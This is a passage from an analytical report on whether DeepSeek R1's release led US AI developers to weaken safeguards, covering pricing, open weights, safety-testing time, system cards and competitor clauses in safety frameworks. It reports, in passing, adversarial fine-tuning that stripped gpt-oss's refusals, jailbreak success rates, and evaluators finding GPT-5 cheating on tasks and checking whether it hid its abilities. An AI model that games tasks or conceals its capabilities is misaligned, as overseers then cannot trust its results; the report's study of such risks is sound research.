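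The largest cut to an existing model came on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI reduced the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 and $40 per million input and output tokens to $2 and $8. Willison (2025) noted that the model was the same, and that an OpenAI employee credited the cut to running it more efficiently. R1 had been out for nearly five months by then, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cost $1.25 and $10 for all but very long prompts, was at least as likely a reason for the cut. The price of OpenAI's main reasoning model fell 7.5-fold in the nine months between o1-preview and the cheaper o3, compared with 5.5-fold to 6.7-fold on the two trends.

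R1 may therefore have added to the price cuts, but most of them would probably have happened anyway. OpenAI and Google cut prices again in 2026, and *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, published by Tom's Hardware, linked those cuts more directly to Chinese models.

The price cuts did not directly weaken any safeguard. OpenAI said it had assessed o3-mini with the same approach as o1, and the o3 it sold in June was the same model it had released in April. Lower profits could still leave less money for safety work. The Obsolete Newsletter's *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* argued that companies selling only AI were racing to make a profit before their products became interchangeable, and that DeepSeek had made this harder. But according to Goldman's *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (2025), OpenAI raised $40 billion at the end of March, so lack of money would be a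 poor explanation for any reductions in its safety work that spring.

### Reasoning models for free users

On 23 January 2025, Altman announced that free users of ChatGPT would get o3-mini. His post, reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s ‘o3-mini’ is free for all users*, came three days after R1's release but four days before Nvidia's shares fell.

The announcement is fairly consistent with a reaction to R1. Altman's post about o3-mini on 17 January had not mentioned free users, and OpenAI had never offered them a reasoning model before. DeepSeek was offering R1 for free on its website and in its app. But OpenAI already had a habit of giving free users limited access to newer models, as it did with GPT-4o in 2024. o3-mini also cost much less than o1, so OpenAI could more easily afford to offer it for free. R1 probably brought the decision forward or made the offer larger, but no one at OpenAI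 has publicly confirmed this.

Giving more people access to a model can raise the total risk even if the model stays the same. Suppose one user in a million tries to get help with a serious crime, and the safeguards fail in one of every 100 such cases. With 10 million users, ten try and, on average, 0.1 get help. With 400 million users, 400 try and four get help. To keep the expected number at 0.1, OpenAI would have to reduce the failure rate to one in 4,000.

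Free accounts also make it easier for someone to return after a ban, since they don't need a new payment card. More conversations are harder to monitor unless the company expands its monitoring at the same rate.

The example exaggerates the risk in one way, because the users most likely to cause serious harm are also the most likely to pay. A $20 monthly subscription might stop a teenager who is curious about computer viruses, but not someone planning a biological attack. For most people who wanted a free reasoning model in early 2025, the alternative was R1, which did worse than o3-mini in the safety comparison described earlier. OpenAI may have reduced the risk from those users by keeping them on its own servers, where it could watch for misuse and block accounts.

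### Showing more of the reasoning

OpenAI had a commercial reason to show users only a summary of its models' reasoning. DeepSeek found that ordinary training on about 800,000 examples, most with the reasoning written out, could turn a base model into a capable reasoner. Epoch AI thought this explained why companies like OpenAI might want to hide their models' reasoning, since a competitor could train on it.

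R1 gave OpenAI less reason to hide its models' reasoning, because anyone could now collect reasoning from DeepSeek's model instead. OpenAI staff promised on Reddit to show more, and six days later, on 6 February, the company began displaying a longer and more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning, though still not the raw text.

The change probably did little harm to safety and may have helped. A user who sees the steps can notice a wrong assumption that a confident final answer would hide. But raw reasoning can contain false or offensive material that the model leaves out of its answer. When OpenAI later published open models with their full reasoning, it advised developers not to show it directly to users. In one demonstration, OpenAI told a model never to use the word "5", and the model wrote the number repeatedly in its reasoning but avoided it in the answer.

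OpenAI chose not to train the model to make its reasoning look better. It wanted the reasoning to remain useful for detecting deception and misuse, and a model trained to write acceptable steps might learn to hide its real reasoning.

### From "the wrong side of history" to gpt-oss

In the same Reddit session, someone asked Altman whether OpenAI would consider publishing model weights. He said the company was discussing it and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that publishing weights was not the company's highest priority (Willison, 2025). According to Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), OpenAI was then fighting the impression that it was losing ground to DeepSeek, which it suspected of having taken its intellectual property.

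Two months later, on 31 March, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model within several months. In June he postponed it until later in the summer, and on 11 July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. Moonshot AI released a strong open model, Kimi K2, the same day, so OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid an unflattering comparison. Still, if OpenAI had only been racing DeepSeek, it would have had little reason to stop a week before launch and cite safety.

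OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) announced two models on 5 August, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger has 117 billion weights and runs on a single high-end chip, while the smaller can run on a good laptop. OpenAI released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. At its highest setting, the larger model scored 80.1% on GPQA Diamond and 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, well above the original R1, but only 44.4% on Aider-Polyglot, where R1 had scored 53.3%. The larger model was about as good as o4-mini, which OpenAI sold as a closed model. Goldman's *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) noted that OpenAI was still keeping its most valuable technology private.

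The case that R1 was a cause is stronger for open weights than for prices. OpenAI had kept its language models closed for more than five years before this change. Altman also changed his public position on open weights within two weeks of R1's release, in a session where he admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead.

People in the industry saw other reasons too. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the data company Databricks, told Goldman that he did not consider the plan a big reaction to DeepSeek. Many customers wanted models that they could adapt and run themselves, and OpenAI had none to sell them. A bank, for instance, might not want its customers' data to leave its own computers, and a manufacturer might want AI in a machine with no internet connection.

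Rao also thought that OpenAI wanted to take influence away from Meta, then the leading Western supporter of open models. Altman mocked Meta when he announced the plan, promising not to copy the clause in Llama's licence that excluded services with more than 700 million monthly users. These reasons existed before January 2025 but had not changed OpenAI's policy. R1 probably helped to change it, and staying closed would have been harder to justify once a Chinese company had published a model close to o1.

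### How published weights escape control

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that once OpenAI has published a model's weights, the company can no longer add safeguards or revoke access. Programs that check conversations on OpenAI's servers do not protect copies that others run, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

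Further training can also undo a model's safety training. An attacker can use the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for maths, but reward the model for complying with dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI did this to gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it still answered ordinary science questions about as well as before.

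A developer can try to prevent this by removing dangerous material from the training data. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological text and roughly halved some other biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose training data had not been reduced in this way, and found no clear difference in biological ability, so the reduction had achieved little.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

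Developers had usually judged the risk of an open model by checking how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues considered this inadequate because a serious attacker would change the model first, so they tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI imagined an attacker with expert staff and perhaps several million dollars of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. It then took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. It removed the model's refusals, trained it to search the web, and gave it biology questions and laboratory procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. For cybersecurity, it used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text.

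A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this threshold, so the researchers used o3 as the main comparison.

| Area | What the retrained gpt-oss could do | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological weapons, but not on finding errors in laboratory procedures | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | Generally the best, by small margins |
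| Cybersecurity | Solved slightly more professional-level puzzles than before, within the margin of error | Worse or no better on every test | Not tested |

Before retraining, the model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, which hid how much it could do. Human experts scored about 20%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also helped run four tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than an updated R1 from May 2025 that could search the web.

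In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. All the models failed every exercise in a simulated computer network unless the researchers gave them hints. More practice with hacking puzzles did not fix the models' main problems, which were general ones such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up too early.

OpenAI concluded that even a well-equipped attacker could not bring gpt-oss to the High level, which contributed to its decision to publish. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their suggestions. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the final judgement itself.

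The study may also have underestimated what attackers could do, because its training sets were small, its tools were simple, and the researchers did not add back the filtered biological texts. But they also did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Still, the study was a more demanding test than a count of refusals, and it is good evidence that OpenAI did not skip its checks to publish the weights.

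### Meta, Google, xAI and Anthropic

After R1, OpenAI moved towards open weights, but most other American developers kept to their earlier policies, and Meta became less committed to openness. R1 therefore does not seem to have pushed the whole industry towards open weights.

| Developer | Before R1 | In 2025, after R1 | Likely effect of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No open language model since GPT-2 | Published gpt-oss in August | Probably contributed |
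| Meta | Published its main Llama models | Published Llama 4 in April, then became more cautious | Unclear |
| Google | Kept Gemini closed and published the smaller Gemma models | Continued both, with Gemma 3 in March | Little visible |
| xAI | Published the weights of Grok-1 in 2024 | Published Grok 2.5, an older model, in August | Little visible |
| Anthropic | Kept all Claude models closed | Made no change | None visible |

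R1 had overtaken Meta's open models, and Meta's executives were considering a closed model in place of Behemoth. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source because very advanced AI would raise new safety concerns.

He may also have had commercial reasons. Open weights had allowed competitors to learn from Meta's work, and once DeepSeek offered a better model for free, Llama brought Meta less prestige. R1 could therefore have pushed Meta towards closed models while it pushed OpenAI towards open ones. OpenAI had little to lose by giving away a second-best model, since it made its money from better ones.

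Google had offered both closed and open model families since 2024, before R1 was released. OpenAI later adopted the same arrangement with gpt-oss.

### Are open weights a form of safety erosion?

OpenAI had treated closed models as a safeguard. On the day of Altman's announcement in March, Lehane wrote that closed models contain important protections against misuse and that open models spread democratic AI around the world. Rao told Goldman that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides".

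The case for calling gpt-oss an erosion of safeguards depends on comparing it with o4-mini. The two models had similar abilities, but OpenAI kept control of o4-mini and permanently gave up control of gpt-oss when it released the weights. If a researcher later discovers that gpt-oss can help with an attack nobody had thought of, OpenAI can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the original.

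Supporters of the release can answer that OpenAI added a weaker model, after more tests than usual, and did not remove any protection from the models it already sold. An attacker who wanted an open model could already choose R1, Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3, and on most of OpenAI's biology tests at least one of these scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before retraining. Open weights also help defenders, because researchers can study how the model reasons, test ways of monitoring it and look for flaws without OpenAI's permission. The company offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws.

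Both sides are partly right because they are measuring different things. OpenAI lost some control over a model of this ability, which counts as a reduction in safeguards by the definition used here. But it did not reduce its testing, and the added danger in August 2025 was probably small. R1 contributed to the loss of control by putting pressure on OpenAI to publish the weights. It also meant that attackers could already download a more capable model than before, which made the added risk of gpt-oss look smaller.

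The second effect could matter more over time. Suppose each new open model scores 4 points higher on a test of biological skill than the best one before it. Each developer can accurately call its own contribution small, but after eight releases the best open model scores 32 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warned about this pattern and recommended judging a model's total danger as well as the danger it adds. They expected that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace. A developer that ran the same test on such a model would have a reason to keep its weights private, regardless of what its competitors had published.

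## Whether safety testing and safety reports were cut back

The most direct evidence that OpenAI's safeguards weakened after R1 came from the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before the company released o3. The article relied on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Goldbach (2025) reproduces it in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*.

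These people said OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some testers of o3 had less than a week. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology mattered less, and called its haste "reckless". Testers discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into their work, according to someone who had worked on the model, so a test lasting a few days would probably have missed them.

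The article also reported complaints about which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to train versions of its models for dangerous tasks, such as making a virus spread more easily, and test them, as it later did with gpt-oss. Such tests require outside experts, specialised data and a lot of computing power. When the article was published, OpenAI had run only limited tests of this kind, on an older and weaker model. The Decoder noted that the system card for o3-mini included such a result only for GPT-4o.

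A former employee objected that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints (versions saved during training) and then released a later version without testing it in the same way.

OpenAI replied that it had shortened its tests by making them more efficient, partly through automation. It said that there was no agreed standard method for testing specially trained versions, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair".

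OpenAI therefore accepted that its tests had become shorter but denied that they had become worse. That is plausible for automatically graded tests, since a computer can ask a model thousands of questions overnight. It is less plausible for open-ended testing, where people look for unforeseen dangers or try to get the best performance out of a model.

Testers who run out of time can underestimate what a model can do, as the tests of o1 in late 2024 show. METR, a non-profit that checks whether AI models could cause catastrophes, gave o1 long computer tasks to complete on its own. According to OpenAI's system card, the model's results improved significantly after METR adapted the software that let it use tools. Even then, METR judged that about 70% of the failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had used a tool incorrectly. If a model failed 60 of 100 tasks and 70% of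 those failures were spurious, a tester who ran out of time would report 40 successes, although the model might be capable of as many as 82.

### Which competitors the sources blamed

The Financial Times's sources attributed the lack of time to "competitive pressures". The article names Meta, Google and xAI as the companies OpenAI was racing against, and does not mention DeepSeek. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* names the same three.

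Some later summaries mentioned DeepSeek. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributed the cut in testing time particularly to competition from developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek. Windows Central described DeepSeek as one of the new competitors that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of. Neither cites anyone at OpenAI for this, so they are not independent evidence that R1 shortened the tests.

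The article does not mention DeepSeek. R1 could still have contributed, because the article gives the three companies as examples and "competitive pressures" could include DeepSeek. But the article appeared less than eleven weeks after the alarm over R1, when DeepSeek was an obvious name to mention. It fits a race to the bottom among American companies better than one that R1 set off.

### How testing time fell before R1

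OpenAI was rushing some of its safety tests eight months before R1 was released. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that testers had fitted their evaluations of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week, despite complaints from employees, to meet the May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one person said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

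A member of the testing team acknowledged that the schedule had been "squeezed", but said a week was enough to finish the tests. The team had rehearsed them for a few weeks beforehand, and had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the results were alarming, the company would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

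That week covered only OpenAI's own tests under its safety framework. Outside experts had been red teaming GPT-4o (attacking it to find weaknesses) since early March. Miclchen's blog post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* puts the outside testing before launch at about two and a half months. Miclchen compiled the post with the help of an AI model and checked only parts of it, but it quotes the developers' and testers' own documents.

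The table separates red teaming from METR's tests, because a company can shorten one without shortening the other.

| OpenAI model | Release | METR's tests before release | Outside red teaming before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Length not published | Up to six months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | None reported until August | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 6 days, or 14 with an early version | About six weeks |
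| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Length not published | Up to nine weeks |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Not described | Up to four weeks in a public contest |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 7 days | No new red teaming by people |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 15 days | Length not published |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Three weeks | Several weeks |

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, and most of the drop in testing time from that level came before R1. By May 2024, OpenAI was completing its main tests for catastrophic risks in a week. METR's shortest test of publicly known length also came before R1. According to OpenAI's system card for o1-preview, METR had a near-final version of the model for only six days, from September 3 to 9, 2024. METR got slightly longer with GPT-4.5, a month after R1, and more than twice as long with o3.

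OpenAI could give different groups access at different times, so METR's 15 days with o3 are consistent with the report that some testers had less than a week. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR still said that it had evaluated o3 in "a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced better performance from the model.

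This greatly weakens the argument that R1 led to shorter testing. If testing fell from 26 weeks for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o and then to five days for o3, R1 could explain at most two days of the roughly 25-week drop. The calculation is rough because the GPT-4 figure includes work by outsiders, unlike the GPT-4o figure. GPT-4 is also an unusual starting point because OpenAI was still developing many of its tests then.

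R1 could still have affected testing in ways these figures do not measure. A company that tests for only a week has little time left to cut, so further pressure would instead reduce the number of testers or the attention managers pay to them. OpenAI had also promised more testing time after GPT-4o, and without R1 it might have kept that promise sooner or more fully.

OpenAI's safety teams had also been shrinking since before R1's release. According to Obsolete, the company disbanded its team for controlling very capable AI in May 2024, moved the head of its team for catastrophic risks to other work in July, and disbanded a team preparing for AGI in October. The next head of the catastrophic-risk team gave up the post in the spring of 2025, after R1 came out.

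### Testing the version that OpenAI released

The complaint that companies test earlier checkpoints than the ones they release also predates R1. OpenAI's system cards for o1-preview and o1 both describe the tested model as "near-final", and METR tested a still earlier version of o1. In December 2024, Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card's tests had not used the model that customers received, and called this unacceptable for a company advancing what AI could do. For o1-preview, OpenAI had found that the final version scored slightly higher on several of the tests.

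OpenAI's practice seems to have improved in the following months. OpenAI specified in its o3-mini card that it had run all the tests on the released version except the red teaming and two persuasion studies with human participants, which used a near-final version. For o3, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, although METR's published work was on earlier versions.

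R1 could not have affected OpenAI's decision to test o3-mini in a public contest, because the contest opened on 4 January, 16 days before R1's release. Participants tried to make a near-final version of the model give illegal advice or produce extremist material. The average user succeeded in 3.6% of attempts, about the same as for o1-mini.

### The missing red teaming of GPT-4.5

The clearest reduction in testing after R1 was for GPT-4.5. OpenAI reused attacks that people had devised for o3-mini and deep research instead of asking people to attack the new model. OpenAI said that its models still had difficulty resisting these attacks, and that the attacks gave an overview of the current risks.

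OpenAI's own results suggest that reusing old attacks was a poor substitute for having people attack GPT-4.5 directly. The attacks devised against o3-mini produced unsafe answers from o3-mini 74% of the time, but only 50% from GPT-4o, 49% from GPT-4.5 and 37% from o1. An attack that works on one model often fails on another, so new attacks aimed at GPT-4.5 would probably have revealed weaknesses that the old ones missed.

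The risk from skipping this step was probably modest. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities, and the company found no significant increase in risk over its existing models. The change also didn't last, since OpenAI went back to human red teamers for o3 and had them attack several versions of the model with images. OpenAI did not attribute the change to competition. It began after R1 at one of the companies most exposed to competition, which is consistent with competitive pressure, but a wish to save effort on a less dangerous model explains it equally well.

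### Outside testing since o3

In the summer of 2025, METR received its first version of GPT-5 four weeks before release and had three weeks to evaluate it. METR could use another AI to review the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not hiding its abilities. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the evaluation "a big step forward".

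Outside testers still usually had days rather than weeks with a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, Anthropic gave the British government's AI Security Institute and the testing company Apollo Research less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to miclchen, the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it would have needed much more time. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026.

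Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. METR had access to o3 for 15 days, about 11 of them working days. Charnock and colleagues point out that longer access also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, so a company in a close race has a reason to refuse it.

The short time Anthropic allowed outside testers is hard to attribute to R1. Anthropic had kept its models closed and did not visibly change course after R1's release, yet it gave testers as little time as OpenAI did, or less. A simpler explanation is that all the leading companies were releasing models frequently.

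OpenAI has also delayed or limited some releases. In June 2026 it first released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, a decision The Information linked to the Trump administration's recent dispute with Anthropic. In August it delayed Astra while it strengthened its security, after its systems had broken into other companies' computers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither decision lengthened OpenAI's usual pre-release tests, but both show that competition did not always determine when it launched a model.

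### When system cards appeared

System cards are easier to track than tests because they have publication dates. The table covers major models and one research tool released by the five main American developers between May 2024 and November 2025. "Same day" means only that the developer published some account of its safety tests at launch. Meta's accounts were much shorter than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

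| Model or tool | Release | System card | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | Same day |
| Meta Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | Same day |
| xAI Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | None | – |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | Same day |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | Same day |
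| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 11 December 2024 | None by early April 2025 | At least 16 weeks |
| **DeepSeek R1** | **20 January 2025** | | |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| xAI Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None | – |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | Same day |
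| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | About 3 weeks |
| Meta Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | Same day |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | Same day |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Same day |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
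| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Same day |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Same day |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | Same day |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | Same day |

Developers published a card on the day of release for four of the seven launches (57%) in the eight months before R1 and for seven of 12 (58%) in the eight months after it. OpenAI did so for two of its three launches before R1 and four of its six after. The two longest delays were for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both released before R1.

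The sample is too small to rule out an effect. Two more late cards after R1 would have lowered the share from 58% to 42%, and a different choice of launches could change the result as much. For example, if GPT-4.1 does not count as a major model, the share after R1 rises to 64%.

The differences between companies are clearer than any change over time. Anthropic and Meta always published a card at launch, both before and after R1. xAI never did, and Google published late for both of its launches in the 16 months around R1. The company therefore predicts a missing card much better than the date does. These differences also fit poorly with the idea that exposure to R1 mattered, because Meta was among the most exposed and kept publishing on time, while Google was less exposed and published late.

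### Why some cards were late or missing

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 would not get a separate system card because it was "not a frontier model", according to Obsolete. But less than seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-4.5 that described that model in the same words. GPT-4.1 also improved significantly on GPT-4o at coding, so it probably fell under OpenAI's promise to report on all significant new models. Not publishing a card was a lapse in reporting, though OpenAI published a full one for the more capable o3 two days later.

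OpenAI described deep research as a frontier model in its safety report, but published the report three weeks after the launch, when it extended the tool from its most expensive subscription to cheaper ones. The first customers used the tool before outsiders could read about its risks. Of all the late reports, this one is the easiest to connect with R1, since OpenAI launched deep research in the week after Altman promised to bring releases forward. A company rushing out a finished product might well leave the report for later. But GPT-4o's report had been almost four times as late without any pressure from R1.

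Google said it regarded the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Many people could already use it, and many considered it the most capable model on the market. According to Obsolete, Fortune reported that the delay broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Google had treated Gemini 2.0 Flash in much the same way since December, so it did not adopt this practice because of R1.

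When a developer publishes a model's safety report late, outsiders cannot check the tests while the model is new. A developer that knows nobody will read the results for weeks also has less reason to be thorough, though a late report does not mean that it skipped the tests.

### How outsiders rated the developers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For each edition, a panel of experts grades the leading developers on their testing, published information, governance and plans for controlling very capable AI. One edition came out the month before R1, and two more came out within the following year.

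| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The Future of Life Institute gave all five American developers a better grade in its December 2025 index than a year earlier. OpenAI and Meta, which R1 arguably threatened most, improved by at least as much as the others. The institute changed its questions and some of its graders between editions, which may explain part of the improvement. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more about the same tests. In the 2025 index, the institute found a published safety framework for each of the five American developers, but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

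Other assessments criticized how little the companies let outsiders check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked OpenAI down because its framework seemed to make outside tests of its safeguards optional. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders could rarely test a model more than a few weeks before launch and almost never saw its training data or internal workings. Access depended on the developer's consent, so a company under competitive pressure could reduce it without breaking a rule.

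## Whether written safety policies were loosened

Safety frameworks, like system cards, have publication dates, so outsiders can track changes to them. A new competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker, would be the change most consistent with a race to the bottom. OpenAI and Google each added their first such clause within three months of R1's release, but Anthropic had already adopted a broad one in October 2024.

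### Marginal risk and rival models

A competitor clause relies on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. Suppose a terrorist group has a 2% chance of making a biological weapon with textbooks and search engines. A rival's model raises the chance to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.1%. The new model adds 1.1 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but only 0.1 points compared with the rival's model. Its developer can therefore report a risk one-eleventh as large by using the rival's model as the baseline.

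In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. The total probability of a rare catastrophe is very hard to estimate, and a comparison can be useful without that estimate. They are concerned about using competitors' models as the baseline, which is unusual in other industries. They find it hard to imagine an airline convincing a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

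By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly.

| Developer | Before R1 | After R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: could loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments. October 2024: could lower safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | Kept the 2024 clause in May 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 |
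| Google DeepMind | May 2024: no clause | 4 February 2025: its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. September 2025: removed that sentence, but could relax security for models no more capable than public ones |
| Meta | No framework | February 2025: a model is critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | No framework | February 2025: considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
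| Amazon | No framework | February 2025: considers what a model adds to public research and tools |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no clause | 15 April 2025: could lower safeguards under stated conditions |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI wrote detailed clauses about lowering their safeguards in response to a rival. Amazon did not mention other companies' models, though its term "existing tools" may include them.

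Meta's danger threshold takes into account what rivals have already released. If a rival's published model gives the same help with a weapon, Meta could conclude that its own model is not critical, because an attacker could use either one. Under OpenAI's policy, the same model would still cross the threshold for biological weapons, because OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. A rival's release could change only the safeguards that OpenAI then required. An open model such as R1 could therefore affect Meta's decisions at an earlier stage than OpenAI's, although Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies its rule.

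Anthropic introduced its broad clause on 15 October 2024, more than a month before DeepSeek previewed R1, so American developers did not get the idea for such a clause from R1.

### The Seoul deadline

Most of the other dates are explained by a deadline. In May 2024, 16 companies, including all five main American developers, signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They also agreed to define the level at which they would consider a risk intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

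This deadline makes it hard to isolate the effect of R1, which DeepSeek released three weeks before the summit. Google published the second version of its framework on 4 February, Amazon published its framework on 10 February, and Meta and Microsoft published theirs the same month. All four would probably have done so without R1.

The deadline explains when the companies published their policies but only partly explains the content. Google's new version appeared eight days after the fall in Nvidia's shares. A large company is unlikely to write a whole safety policy in eight days, but it could add a sentence about its competitors. Only a draft from before 20 January could show whether Google did so, and Google has not published one.

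Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also had no earlier framework to loosen, so even a policy with a lenient threshold committed them to more than they had promised before.

OpenAI's clause is the best candidate for an effect of R1, because the Seoul deadline does not explain it. OpenAI already had a framework, and it published the new version two months after the Paris summit and 85 days after R1's release.

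### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

In announcing the new version, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set four conditions for lowering its requirements after a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
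- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), adds that the company would share information to support its claim that it was still the more careful of the two developers. The stated purpose of this condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety."

These conditions are much stricter than Google's sentence of February 2025. But OpenAI also lets competitors influence its decisions in a less visible way. Before a release, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, taking into account, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not require itself to publicly acknowledge this routine judgement.

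Some evidence links the clause to R1. OpenAI wrote that a growing number of companies were producing advanced models, and a month earlier Lehane had told the White House that DeepSeek was close behind. But OpenAI did not name DeepSeek in the policy. It did acknowledge that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track.

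Anthropic's clause was six months old by then, and the OpenAI staff who drew on Anthropic's policy must have known about it. OpenAI most likely adapted Anthropic's idea. R1 may have made that idea more attractive by showing that a company with weak safeguards could come close to the American leaders.

### What else OpenAI changed

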